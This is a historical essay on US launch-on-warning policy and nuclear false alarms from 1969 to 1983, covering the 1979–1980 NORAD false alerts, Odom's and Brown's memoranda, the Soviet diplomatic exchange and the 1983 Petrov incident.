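The White House had some figures on that danger in 1969. Senator Albert Gore Sr. and other opponents of missile defense had suggested launch on warning as another way to save the ICBMs, and Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, needed a reply for newspaper columnists. Lawrence Lynn, a defense analyst on his staff, wrote a paper in which he called the idea "dangerous and irresponsible" because of the warning system's errors. He wrote that half of the initial reports from over-the-horizon radar were false. This radar bounced radio signals between the ground and the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and detected rockets that disturbed the signals. Lynn expected the new satellite to do much better, with perhaps one false alarm a year.

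Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, publicly raised a similar objection that year. According to Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'*, York thought the idea was technically workable but feared that a false alarm, or a small or accidental Soviet attack, could set off a full launch.

Two years later McDonnell Douglas analysts dismissed such fears, writing that the chance of a false alarm from any one warning system was negligible, and that the chance of matching false alarms from two systems that measured different things was "infinitesimal". But they gave a rate of one false alarm every six months for over-the-horizon radar, after up to five minutes of processing. That rate is not negligible, though it is compatible with Lynn's claim that half of the radar's *initial* reports were false, since operators could reject many reports before they became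 alarms. For BMEWS the analysts estimated no more than one false alarm in seven years, and noted that there had been none since its completion in 1966. Five years without a false alarm is weak evidence for so low a rate, because a system that averaged one every three years would still have about a 19 percent chance of producing none in five.

The claim about two systems holds up much better, provided that their errors are independent. The earlier example of two sensors with one false alarm a year each, which coincide about once in 26,000 years, follows from a general formula:

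coincidences per year ≈ false alarms per year from A × false alarms per year from B × length of the window in years

The window in that example is 20 minutes, from ten minutes before one alarm to ten minutes after it. If the satellite produced one false alarm a year and over-the-horizon radar produced two, their false alarms would coincide about once in 13,000 years. Even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten, coincidences would be very rare. This is a strong mathematical case for dual phenomenology.

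The calculation fails when one fault can imitate both sensors. After the sensors detect something, computers combine their reports, and communications equipment turns the results into messages for the command posts. A fault there lies downstream of both sensors. Multiplying the sensors' error rates reveals nothing about how often it will happen. The correct sum is

false agreement per year ≈ independent coincidences per year + shared faults per year

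and the second term can easily swamp the first. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. If only one in a hundred of those faults looked like an attack confirmed by both kinds of sensor (an invented proportion), the command posts would see false agreement about once in 40 years. That is some 650 times as often as the independent calculation suggests.

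A fault of this type occurred in June 1980. A failed chip in the equipment that wrote NORAD's messages to the other command posts randomly replaced zeros with 2s in the spaces for the number of missiles launched. SAC's screens showed SLBMs and then ICBMs on their way, although no sensor had detected either. The satellites and the newer submarine-warning radars also sent their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon, so officers there could see that these sensors had detected nothing. BMEWS sent its data only to NORAD. Requiring two sensors to agree therefore protects against a downstream fault only if someone can compare the sensors' own data.

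Independent sensors will also all correctly detect a real missile that is not part of an attack, and adding more sensors cannot establish why it was fired. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine-based ballistic missiles for training, and the unusual track of one led to a threat assessment conference.

McDonnell Douglas was also confident because a serious attacker would have to hit bomber bases and command centers in the first few minutes, so nuclear explosions on American territory would confirm the warning before any Minuteman launched. This check existed only because Minuteman was slow to launch. The faster procedures that the analysts recommended as a defense against pindown would weaken it.

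### From the warning to the launch

In the McDonnell Douglas timeline for an ICBM attack, satellites would report the attack within about two minutes. After the president decided to launch, Pentagon staff would need four minutes to prepare and send the order. Launch crews would need 11 minutes to decode, check and carry out the order, and each missile would then remain vulnerable for about three minutes of powered flight. These steps would take about 20 of the timeline's 30 minutes, leaving about ten for NORAD to assess the attack, for officials to reach the president and for him to decide.

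The analysts found the 11 minutes surprising. They had heard that the Air Force had once allowed six minutes, a limit some crews could not meet. Some of the delay came from a safeguard against one crew launching alone. Fifty missiles shared five linked launch centers, and any center could cancel a launch order from another, so a launch had to wait for the slowest crew. The missiles also needed a common starting time so that warheads sent to the same area would not destroy one another.

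Other estimates were shorter. Blair told the Archive that crews in the early 1970s needed three minutes at most, and that the 11-minute figure may have been left over from the late 1960s. The RAND group calculated that Minuteman could reach high altitude seven minutes after the president's decision. Subtracting those seven minutes and two more for the satellite report leaves about 21 minutes of a Soviet ICBM's flight, close to the 20 or so that a naval officer mentioned to a government advisory committee. Everything else had to happen in that time, so the president would get only part of it.

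Submarines made the timetable far worse. In the 1971 calculation, submarine-launched missiles on ordinary paths reached the Minuteman bases in 10 to 14 minutes. Even if the president took no time to decide, the first Minuteman could not launch until about 18 minutes after the attack began and would not be safe until about 21. With satellites watching the oceans and crews back at six minutes, those figures would fall to about 11 and 14 minutes. The analysts concluded that the president would have time to decide only if Soviet submarines stayed at least 500 miles from the coast, and even then less than two minutes.

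But they doubted that the Soviet Union could keep the missiles pinned down. The most damaging X-rays from a nuclear explosion disappear within microseconds, so an attacker would have to keep setting off warheads until its ICBMs arrived. Over some bases that meant two explosions every 50 seconds. On assumptions that favored the attacker, keeping this up over the whole force for twenty minutes would take about 900 missiles on 56 submarines, more than the Soviet Union could build in five years. The United States could also launch missiles at intervals from randomly chosen silos, accepting the loss of some so that others escaped.

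The president might not survive long enough to give the order. The same analysts noted that submarines could hit Washington with little or no warning, and that after a surprise attack it might take hours to assemble the surviving leaders and establish who was in charge. In 1970 a Pentagon review panel had warned that a president might not be able to confirm an attack until nuclear weapons exploded.

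Pentagon analysts returned to these problems in Murray's *Interim Report on the PD-18 Study Modernization of the ICBM Force* (1978), which a senior official sent to Harold Brown, by then Secretary of Defense. They accepted that a believable ability to launch under attack might strengthen deterrence, but they rejected launching under attack as a way to preserve the ICBM force. Every potential successor to the president would have to know the warning system well, and authority would have to pass quickly to one of them if communications with the president failed. The analysts also wrote that a president *could* decide within a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

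### SIOP-5D and Odom's memorandum

Brown supported an option anyway, as a temporary measure. *Insuring Survivability* (1980), a paper on basing a new missile, quotes his warning that the Soviet SS-18, with ten warheads, would put most American silos at risk within a year or two. A replacement that could survive an attack was years away. The Carter administration's review of nuclear targeting, led by the defense official Leon Sloss, repeated the objections about accidental war and forced decisions, but recommended a limited launch, by ICBMs alone, that would strike a broad set of military and command targets while trying to limit civilian deaths. In a memorandum on the review, the Department of Defense promised to develop such an option promptly. Brown instructed that it be ready during 1981–1982 and stay out of the war plan until it fitted the other attack options.

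A version of launch on warning entered the American war plan on October 1, 1979, when a new edition of the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), SIOP-5D, took effect. The SIOP assigned American nuclear weapons to targets. The new edition included an option called launch under attack, which used only Minuteman missiles. The Joint Chiefs defined the term as carrying out the plan after tactical warning of a nuclear attack and before the first impact. In 1960 the National Security Council's Planning Board had doubted that any warning system could justify launching missiles before bombs exploded, but the new option provided for such a launch.

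Two days later, at four in the morning, the Pentagon's command center telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. According to Odom's memorandum of the same day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), he was told that one of three West Coast radars had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the rules, the duty officer should have brought Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs into the call. He held back because no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted time of impact passed. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the report to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

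A second radar was enough of a check in this case, but a different kind of sensor is a stronger one, since two radars can mistake the same piece of debris for a missile. Odom still found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The White House could have connected the president at once, he wrote, but the data were too uncertain to support a confident decision.

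On October 8 he asked Brzezinski to get the new option withdrawn. Odom's *Launch From Under Attack* (1979) argued that the warning system was not good enough to establish that the ICBMs were under attack, and that an attacker would probably disable it. He also objected to the targets, which were some conventional forces and "empty Soviet silos" whose missiles had already been launched. He could not see what the strike would achieve beyond provoking a larger response. If the president ordered a major attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first strike would destroy many of the American warheads arriving in the second. Finally, news of the option might leak and contradict the government's stated policy of controlling escalation.

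The National Security Archive thinks the memorandum probably did not go beyond Brzezinski's desk. Odom's complaint about the targets was strong even if the sensors worked perfectly, because the option did not match the broader set of targets that Sloss's review had recommended. His complaint about warning was less complete. On November 9, less than six weeks after SIOP-5D took effect, NORAD's computers falsely showed a mass attack, and the sensors helped officers disprove it.

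The record from 1960 to 1979 strongly suggests that the government knew about the risk of false alarms when it adopted the option to launch on warning. Opponents repeatedly warned of this risk, and Brown, the option's most important supporter, acknowledged it. They disagreed about whether the deterrent benefit was worth the risk, and no document contains a reliable measure of either.

### An option that might not work

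In September 1981 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed ways to base the MX, a planned ICBM. Its report, *MX Missile Basing*, judged launch under attack technically feasible if the government substantially improved its warning and communications systems. But a president would have to make an "unprecedentedly weighty decision" in a few minutes based on remote-sensor data, and doubts about errors and disruption would always remain.

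That summer, the Pentagon had reached a gloomier conclusion about its existing equipment. In one scenario, even with American forces already on high alert, attacks on the command and communications network began only 3.5 minutes after the first SLBM emerged from the water. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. McDonnell Douglas had allowed longer than that just to prepare and send the order. For a surprise attack, the Pentagon rated the chance of assured execution "extremely low". Launch on warning was meant to protect against a surprise attack, but it could therefore fail in a well-planned one. It would still be available during a false alarm, when nothing would be destroying the communications lines.

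U.S. officials tried to repair the network and kept their intentions vague. In 1980, President Carter stated in Presidential Directive 59 that launch on warning was not American policy, but he called for prepared options that would make it possible. President Reagan replaced that directive with National Security Decision Directive 13 on October 19, 1981 (Reagan Library, *NSDD-13*, 2011). In the new directive, titled *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, Reagan kept the policy of not relying on an irrevocable launch on warning, but required the government to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what it would do.

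That instruction followed Brown's argument about deterrence, even though it would leave the Soviet government unsure of American policy, as Gerard Smith had warned in 1970. Reagan also ordered the bombers to be ready to take off on warning, since they could still turn back. The missile option remained in the SIOP, and during the 1980s planners added bombers and SLBMs to it because SAC had convinced Brown that Minuteman alone could not meet the plan's objectives.

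## 1979–1980: The false alerts at NORAD

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed hundreds of Soviet missiles heading for North America. Launch under attack had been in the war plan for 39 days. NORAD's computers passed such warnings on automatically, so the same picture appeared at SAC headquarters in Nebraska, the Pentagon and other command centers. The attack was believable because the missiles were heading for the command centers, bombers and land-based missiles that a Soviet planner would want to destroy first, according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015).

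Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, reconstructed the next few minutes in a top-secret memorandum for President Carter. Odom (1979) forwarded it to Brzezinski on November 21 in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the display was false, so they began the procedures for responding to a mass attack. An officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, had noticed discrepancies, and NORAD's staff soon did too. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The display showed more than 200 SLBMs in flight, but the radars, also working normally, had detected none. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the officers concluded that there was no attack.

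By then NORAD had alerted its interceptor force, and aircraft had begun taking off. Ten fighters went up, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though without Carter or Brown on board. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), a briefing for NATO allies, said that the fighters carried no nuclear weapons and turned back within minutes. It also blamed the takeoffs on an earlier alert, but the National Security Archive, citing Sagan, points out that there was no earlier alert.

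Accounts differ on how far the alarm spread. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft took part and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown wanted to reassure the president, but he also had reason to be accurate, because he was writing in secret to someone who could check with SAC. Bomber crews did start their engines during a different false alarm the following June, and later writers may have confused the two events.

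A headline in the National Security Archive's 2020 collection on the alerts is harder to reconcile with Brown's memorandum. According to the headline, 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". That conclusion should have led to a missile attack conference, but nobody called one. NORAD officers also told Senator Hart the next month that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. The headline is probably wrong about NORAD's conclusion, but its figure of 1,400 may well be right, since Brown counted only SLBMs.

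### Test software on a live computer

According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was using its main warning computers, the 427M system, to test software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulated attack "was inexplicably transferred" to the regular display. Newspapers soon reported, from Pentagon briefings, that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, which the Archive calls a distortion. The State Department told the allies that part of a recorded test scenario had gone out to other commands, so a recording was involved, but nobody has shown that a technician picked up the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. In March 1980 his successor, General James Hartinger, still could not determine whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

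Retraining a careless technician would not have been enough, because NORAD was developing software on the same computers it used to watch for a real attack. Its officers had seen the problem and asked for a separate, isolated computer for testing. They told Hart that the request had been turned down for "lack of funds".

Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called Brown's memorandum explaining the incident "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and wrote that he could not work out from it what had happened, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a State Department collection of documents. Brown had nevertheless written that the Pentagon had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning.

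Test data was mistaken for real data twice more within four months. Two Pentagon memorandums in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describe the incidents. On March 5, 1980, engineers were testing a new submarine-warning radar on the West Coast, not yet in service. Two simulations ran properly, but in the next one the radar's computer treated a simulated missile as real, and NORAD held a missile display conference a minute later. The following day NORAD tested its link to a warning satellite. Everyone concerned had three days' notice, a general was supervising, and the command posts were on an open telephone line. But someone set a switch at the satellite's ground station in Australia to the wrong position, and the test data was sent out as real data. One memorandum attributes the error to the operator in Australia, and the other to an operator in Colorado who gave him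 the wrong instruction.

No forces reacted on either day, and everyone quickly recognized the errors, so the new precautions limited the damage, but they had not kept the test data out of the live system. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, immediately sent an assistant secretary to NORAD to look for further corrections. A week later, Hartinger assured the Air Force chief of staff that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the November false alert.

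### June 1980: an attack made of 2s

At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on June 3, 1980, the display at SAC headquarters showed two SLBMs approaching the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, 200 of them according to the National Security Archive. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. But SAC's duty controller had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers at any indication of an attack, so he sent the crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

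The display then cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut down their engines but stay on board. Soon the display showed incoming ICBMs. Later, SLBMs appeared on the Pentagon's screens. The duty officer there called a missile display conference and then a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater found that staff at all four command posts were by then convinced that the data were wrong. He called the second conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack.

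The checklist for a threat assessment conference required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it flew for several hours. The president's command aircraft taxied into position near Washington but did not take off. The *New York Times* reported that missile crews had also gone to a higher state of alert, a detail missing from the Pentagon's internal fact sheet.

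Officers recognized the error within minutes, and Hart and Goldwater listed three clues. The satellites and radars had detected nothing. The numbers on the screens did not change as they would in a real attack. The displays at SAC and the Pentagon showed different attacks, although both received their data from NORAD.

In November two of these clues had been missing, because the simulation showed a plausible attack and appeared at all the main command posts at once. Officers had to rely mainly on the sensors, which showed no attack.

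The June fault came from a precaution against missing an attack. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. When the failed chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, a message could show 002 missiles at one command post and 200 at another. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of their outgoing messages.

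NORAD kept the system running in the same configuration, hoping that the fault would recur so that its source could be found. It recurred at 3:38 p.m. on June 6. SAC and the Pentagon again saw false warnings of ICBMs, and SAC again sent crews to start their engines. According to a White House memorandum from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), only some crews started them, the president's command aircraft stayed put, and officers settled the matter without a threat assessment conference. NORAD then switched to a backup computer.

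Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. Four sets of specialists examined the tarnish on its pins and concluded that the tarnish had not caused the failure. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The chip remains the most likely cause because it was part of the equipment that produced the errors, but the Pentagon's own task force was not completely certain. An earlier false alert, on May 28, was a minor forerunner of those in June.

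### Brzezinski's 3 a.m. call

The best-known story about these alerts comes from a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA. The passage, quoted by the National Security Archive, gives the story as Brzezinski told it to Gates. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to confirm the launch and make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

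The alarm on November 9, 1979, came at 8:50 a.m. in Colorado, or 10:50 a.m. in Washington, according to Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, so nobody would have needed to wake Brzezinski. The Archive's 2012 account nevertheless dated the call that woke him to that day, and UPI (2019) repeated the early hour in an anniversary article.

June 3, 1980, fits the hour much better. An alarm that began at 2:26 a.m. and continued through several changing displays could easily have led to telephone calls around three. Odom was listening that night, because the Archive's 2020 collection quotes him as saying "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". The sudden jump in the number of missiles also resembles the June display. The figure of 2,200 contains only 2s and zeros, as a number produced by the faulty chip would. However, the Archive's examples have three digits, and a chip that wrote only 2s could not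 turn 000 into 250.

Other details in Gates's story belong to November. He ended it by explaining that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, which is how newspapers explained the November alarm. His first figure is also fairly close to the 200 or more SLBMs in Brown's memorandum. Odom did receive a call at four in the morning on October 3, 1979, about the supposed missile off Oregon, but the duty officer did not involve Brzezinski.

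Brzezinski or Gates therefore seems to have combined at least two alarms. If Odom made the calls, he most likely made them on June 3, 1980, and the tape was a later addition to the story. The claim that Brzezinski came within a minute of waking Carter is much less certain, because it depends on Gates's account of a conversation, published 16 years after the event. Whichever night it was, Brzezinski waited for confirmation before calling Carter, although in Gates's account he was already convinced that the United States had to strike back.

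### Thousands of conferences, four serious ones

Hart and Goldwater published yearly counts from NORAD's records for all three levels of conference, from the missile display conference among duty officers to the missile attack conference, which would have included the president. These counts give some idea of how unusual the alarms were.

| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
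| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Officers held about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and nearly 12 a day in the first half of 1980. The senators did not explain the increase. These conferences also covered changes to the sensors' position or settings, so the rise need not mean that the sensors were producing more errors. Conferences on possible threats rose from about three every two weeks to more than five. Only about one in 37 possible threats led to a threat assessment conference.

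The causes of those four conferences had little in common. On October 3, 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, falsely reported a missile. Two days later, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, wrote that the cause was still undetermined and that the obvious explanation, a falling Soviet space object, now seemed less likely. The radar's software was supposed to recognize such objects. A year later, Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a falling rocket body without mentioning any doubt.

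The March 1980 alert involved real missiles. The Soviet Union often launched missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, and *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) called the launches themselves "not unusual". But from the early part of one missile's flight, NORAD could calculate only a fan-shaped area where it might land, and that area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

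False messages from NORAD's computers and communications equipment caused the conferences of November 9, 1979, and June 3, 1980, and put crews on alert and command aircraft in the air. None of the 3,703 routine conferences had such a cause. NORAD had counted thousands of harmless detections, but it kept no records of its equipment's false messages before June 1980.

The level of a conference is also a poor measure of how close officers came to believing an attack was under way. The June 3 conference began after they had stopped believing it, and on June 6 bomber crews started their engines in response to the alarm without any threat assessment conference.

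### The repairs and the senators' question

The failures finally led the Pentagon to fund a separate test center. Officials approved it in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18, and it began limited operation on September 29, 1980. Developers could now test software on computers with no electrical connection to those in Cheyenne Mountain. This addressed the cause of the November alarm more directly than a rule requiring permission.

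NORAD also stopped using the attack format for its line checks. The new message showed only whether the line was working, so no single wrong digit could turn it into an attack warning. A new display showed NORAD's officers what they were sending to the other command posts, and an alarm sounded if a message included a missile count.

New software could detect changes made while a message was being assembled. It attached a check number calculated from the original contents. In a much simpler version, the check number would be the sum of the digits, so 000 would carry the check number 0. If a chip changed the message to 200, the digits would add up to 2, not 0, and the receiving computer would reject it. The method works only if the check number is calculated before the message reaches the faulty part.

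SAC's duty officer no longer had to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors. Hart and Goldwater thought starting the engines on June 3 had been prudent, because bombers have only a few minutes to escape and can take off without flying toward their targets. The comparison took some of that time, but probably not much, since SAC already had the sensor data on its own displays.

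The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June, because people had correctly rejected the false warnings. They were less sure that crews would recognize a real attack. They found "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that followed a stream of false data.

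The senators did not answer their own question, but it was a fair one. Between June 3 and June 6, NORAD was deliberately running equipment that it expected to produce false warnings. If a real attack had begun then, officers would have had good reason to treat its first signs as the fault returning. A continuous telephone conference between NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon gave them strong protection, and they could still see the direct sensor data, but an attack on the communications network could have cut off both. The senators wrote that checklists would help under that pressure, but they doubted that a checklist could cover every situation, or that the controllers' training struck the right balance between following a list and using their judgment.

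Hart and Goldwater also criticized the organization behind the equipment. Four Air Force commands shared responsibility for the warning system, and nobody had enough authority over the whole of it. The senators wanted one commander to manage its resources, but they wanted the officers who judged whether an attack was real to stay separate from those who would respond to it. NORAD had to buy its computers through the rules that governed payroll machines. Planners had conceived the system in 1968, but it began operating only in 1979. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, was also concerned about the equipment. According to the National Security Archive, it and others doubted that the Pentagon's worldwide command computer system could meet NORAD's needs, a subject that NORAD's officers had avoided when they briefed Hart in December. The auditors later wrote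 their own report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?*

Brown was more candid with Carter than the Pentagon was with the press. He considered the situation "very serious" and warned that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. As Time reported when the memorandum became public, he expected the automated parts of the system to produce misleading indications "from time to time", but he saw "no chance" that anyone would take irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. The record supports his expectation of further errors much better than his certainty about how people would respond. Officers had rejected every false warning so far, but that record was short and came entirely from peacetime.

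In July, Odom (1980) noted in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* that Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, thought it might help politically if the White House seemed to be in charge of a study.

### Brezhnev's complaint

Moscow's first known reaction to the November alarm came four days later, on November 13, when the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to Carter. Some official notes date it to November 14, but Vance wrote to Carter on the 13th that Dobrynin had delivered it "today".

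Brezhnev wrote that the false signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that such errors had to be excluded completely, "not 99 but all 100 per cent". No warning system could meet that standard, and the Soviet one failed to meet it in 1983. His stronger complaint was that, as press reports suggested, nobody had told the president or the Secretary of Defense about the alarm, so the world could find itself on the edge of a precipice without American leaders knowing. Carter was also unhappy that he hadn't been told. According to the Office of the Historian, he wrote on Brown's memorandum, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately."

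American officials paid more attention to Brezhnev's motives. NATO ministers were to decide on December 12 whether to deploy new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and public doubts about American control of nuclear weapons could affect the vote. Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* called the message "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". Odom wanted a sharp reply, but reported that Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, saw no reason to send another protest. Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" beside that sentence, but Washington sent a protest.

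Shulman also thought the Soviet concern was reasonable. In a memorandum to Vance on November 16, he wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that he was disturbed by the complacency about handling them. He asked whether Americans would not worry if they learned that a similar alarm in the Soviet Union had sent a dozen planes into the air. He called the proposed reply "kindergarten stuff" and parts of it gratuitously insulting. But Vance had approved the harsher version by accident and did not want to reopen the matter.

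The United States delivered its reply at a much lower diplomatic level than the original message, with a State Department official reading it to a Soviet diplomat on December 4. In it, the United States called Brezhnev's assertions "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviet government answered on December 19 that it had not meant to start an argument and that its concern had been "profound and natural". Within days Soviet troops were moving into Afghanistan, and relations became much worse.

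Moscow raised the subject again on June 16, when Dobrynin asked Edmund Muskie, Vance's successor, about the June alerts. Muskie replied that human judgment would keep false signals from creating a danger of war. American reporters had meanwhile asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert, raise their own forces' readiness and set off a chain reaction. A defense official could say only that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

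Neither government seems to have invoked the 1971 accidents agreement, in which they had promised to notify each other of certain incidents that might lead to nuclear war. Brezhnev did not mention it, and neither side appeals to it in the National Security Archive's account of the exchange. This is surprising because the State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) lists technical malfunction among the dangers that led to the agreement. However, the November alarm lasted only minutes and involved no real missile or unidentified object, so American officials could argue that they had nothing to report.

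Washington and Moscow already had a fast way to communicate in an emergency. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a secret protocol of September 1976 that updated the arrangements for the hotline between them. From March 30, 1977, according to *MOLINK Procedures* (1977), the two governments could send each other short emergency messages made up of an agreed code word and a number. After the November alarm, however, the Soviet complaint went through an ambassador, and Washington took three weeks to answer it.

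## 1983: The Petrov alarm and the Able Archer exercise

When Brezhnev complained about NORAD's computers in November 1979, Soviet officers had already mistaken test data for a missile attack at least twice. On January 13, 1978, the commander of a warning radar in the Soviet Far East put on a demonstration for a visiting Communist Party official. He ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and it reported missiles coming from China. The alarm reached every higher command post, including the General Staff's in Moscow. Officers at the warning army's headquarters then called it off about seven minutes before the predicted impact. In March 1979, Soviet equipment treated calibration data showing the path of an American missile as real.

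*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) recounts both cases. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, found almost no official documents on Soviet accidents, so he relied mainly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He also describes a fault in the mid-1970s that automatically ordered about thirty missile-force command posts to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed. The crews at the others correctly decided that the order was a mistake, but their disobedience would worry a government that depends on retaliation.

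By 1983 relations between Moscow and Washington were very poor. In March, President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and proposed a defense against its missiles, partly based in space. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe, including the Pershing II, which could reach the western Soviet Union within minutes. That autumn a Soviet satellite raised a false alarm. Six weeks later, NATO headquarters exchanged real messages about nuclear strikes as part of an exercise. If the exercise frightened Soviet officers, it was because they misread it.

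### How the Oko satellites looked for missiles

Soviet radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave at most about 15 minutes' warning. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the Soviet Union hoped to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes with satellites called Oko ("eye"), which would detect missiles soon after launch.

The first Oko satellites could not pick out a burning rocket motor against the Earth's surface. Their designers therefore had them view the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a rising missile would appear against black space. This worked only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from a Minuteman at the end of its powered flight (Podvig 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). The low angle also dimmed sunlight reflected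 from the ground or low clouds, because the light had to travel a long way through the atmosphere, which absorbed much of the infrared.

Each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit that carried it from about 600 kilometers above the Earth to almost 40,000 and back, twice a day. It could observe the missile fields for about six hours in every 24, so continuous coverage required at least four satellites. The designers planned for nine, and overlapping coverage reduced the risk that sunlight would blind every satellite in view at once. In September 1983 seven were working. At six hours a day each, an average of 1.75 satellites were observing the fields at any moment, so for part of each day there was only one.

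The satellites did not cover submarines, because Soviet planners thought that SLBMs alone could not seriously threaten their missile forces. The satellites were also unreliable. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 self-destructed before the charges were left out in 1983. The military had nevertheless accepted the system for full service in December 1982.

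Shortly after midnight in Moscow on September 26, 1983, a few days after the equinox, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit. Malmstrom Air Force Base, a Minuteman base in Montana, lay on a line between the satellite and the sun. Forden and colleagues suggest that high clouds over the base acted as mirrors. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but in this alignment they could send a strong beam toward the satellite, and high clouds have little air above them to absorb it. The satellite's grazing view, which was supposed to suppress reflected sunlight, would then have made it far brighter. The computer would have counted another launch each time the light caught another cloud.

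This is an informed guess, since nobody has shown that the clouds were there. It fits a Soviet commission's finding that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. In 1984 the Soviet Union also began stationing a warning satellite in geostationary orbit, fixed over the Atlantic, where it saw the missile fields from a different direction. Forden and colleagues count this in favor of their explanation, but the satellite was also a useful backup for a system that kept losing satellites, so it is weak evidence about clouds.

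### Why Petrov called the alarm false

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge that night at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control center south of Moscow. The computer reported one launch and, a few minutes later, four more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong, but the picture from the satellite did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the warning army's command post that the alarm was false.

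Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He did not expect a surprise attack, even in a tense year. He thought the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive strike, so a launch of only five missiles made no sense to him. He also distrusted the satellites, which were new and had given false alarms before.

Petrov's argument that five missiles were too few for a real attack was stronger for ICBMs than it would have been for other weapons. A handful of warheads could kill the Soviet leadership, and Soviet planners worried about such a strike. The obvious weapons for it were SLBMs fired from close range or, once deployed, Pershing IIs. Five ICBMs from Montana would have taken about half an hour to arrive, which would have given the leaders time to leave, and would have left nearly the whole Soviet arsenal intact.

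The lack of radar detections, which popular accounts often mention, could have reassured Petrov only later. By Forden and colleagues' figures, the radars would have detected ICBMs about 15 minutes after the satellites did, so they would have shown nothing in the first few minutes even in a real attack. Podvig, who draws on an interview with Petrov, mentions the missing picture instead.

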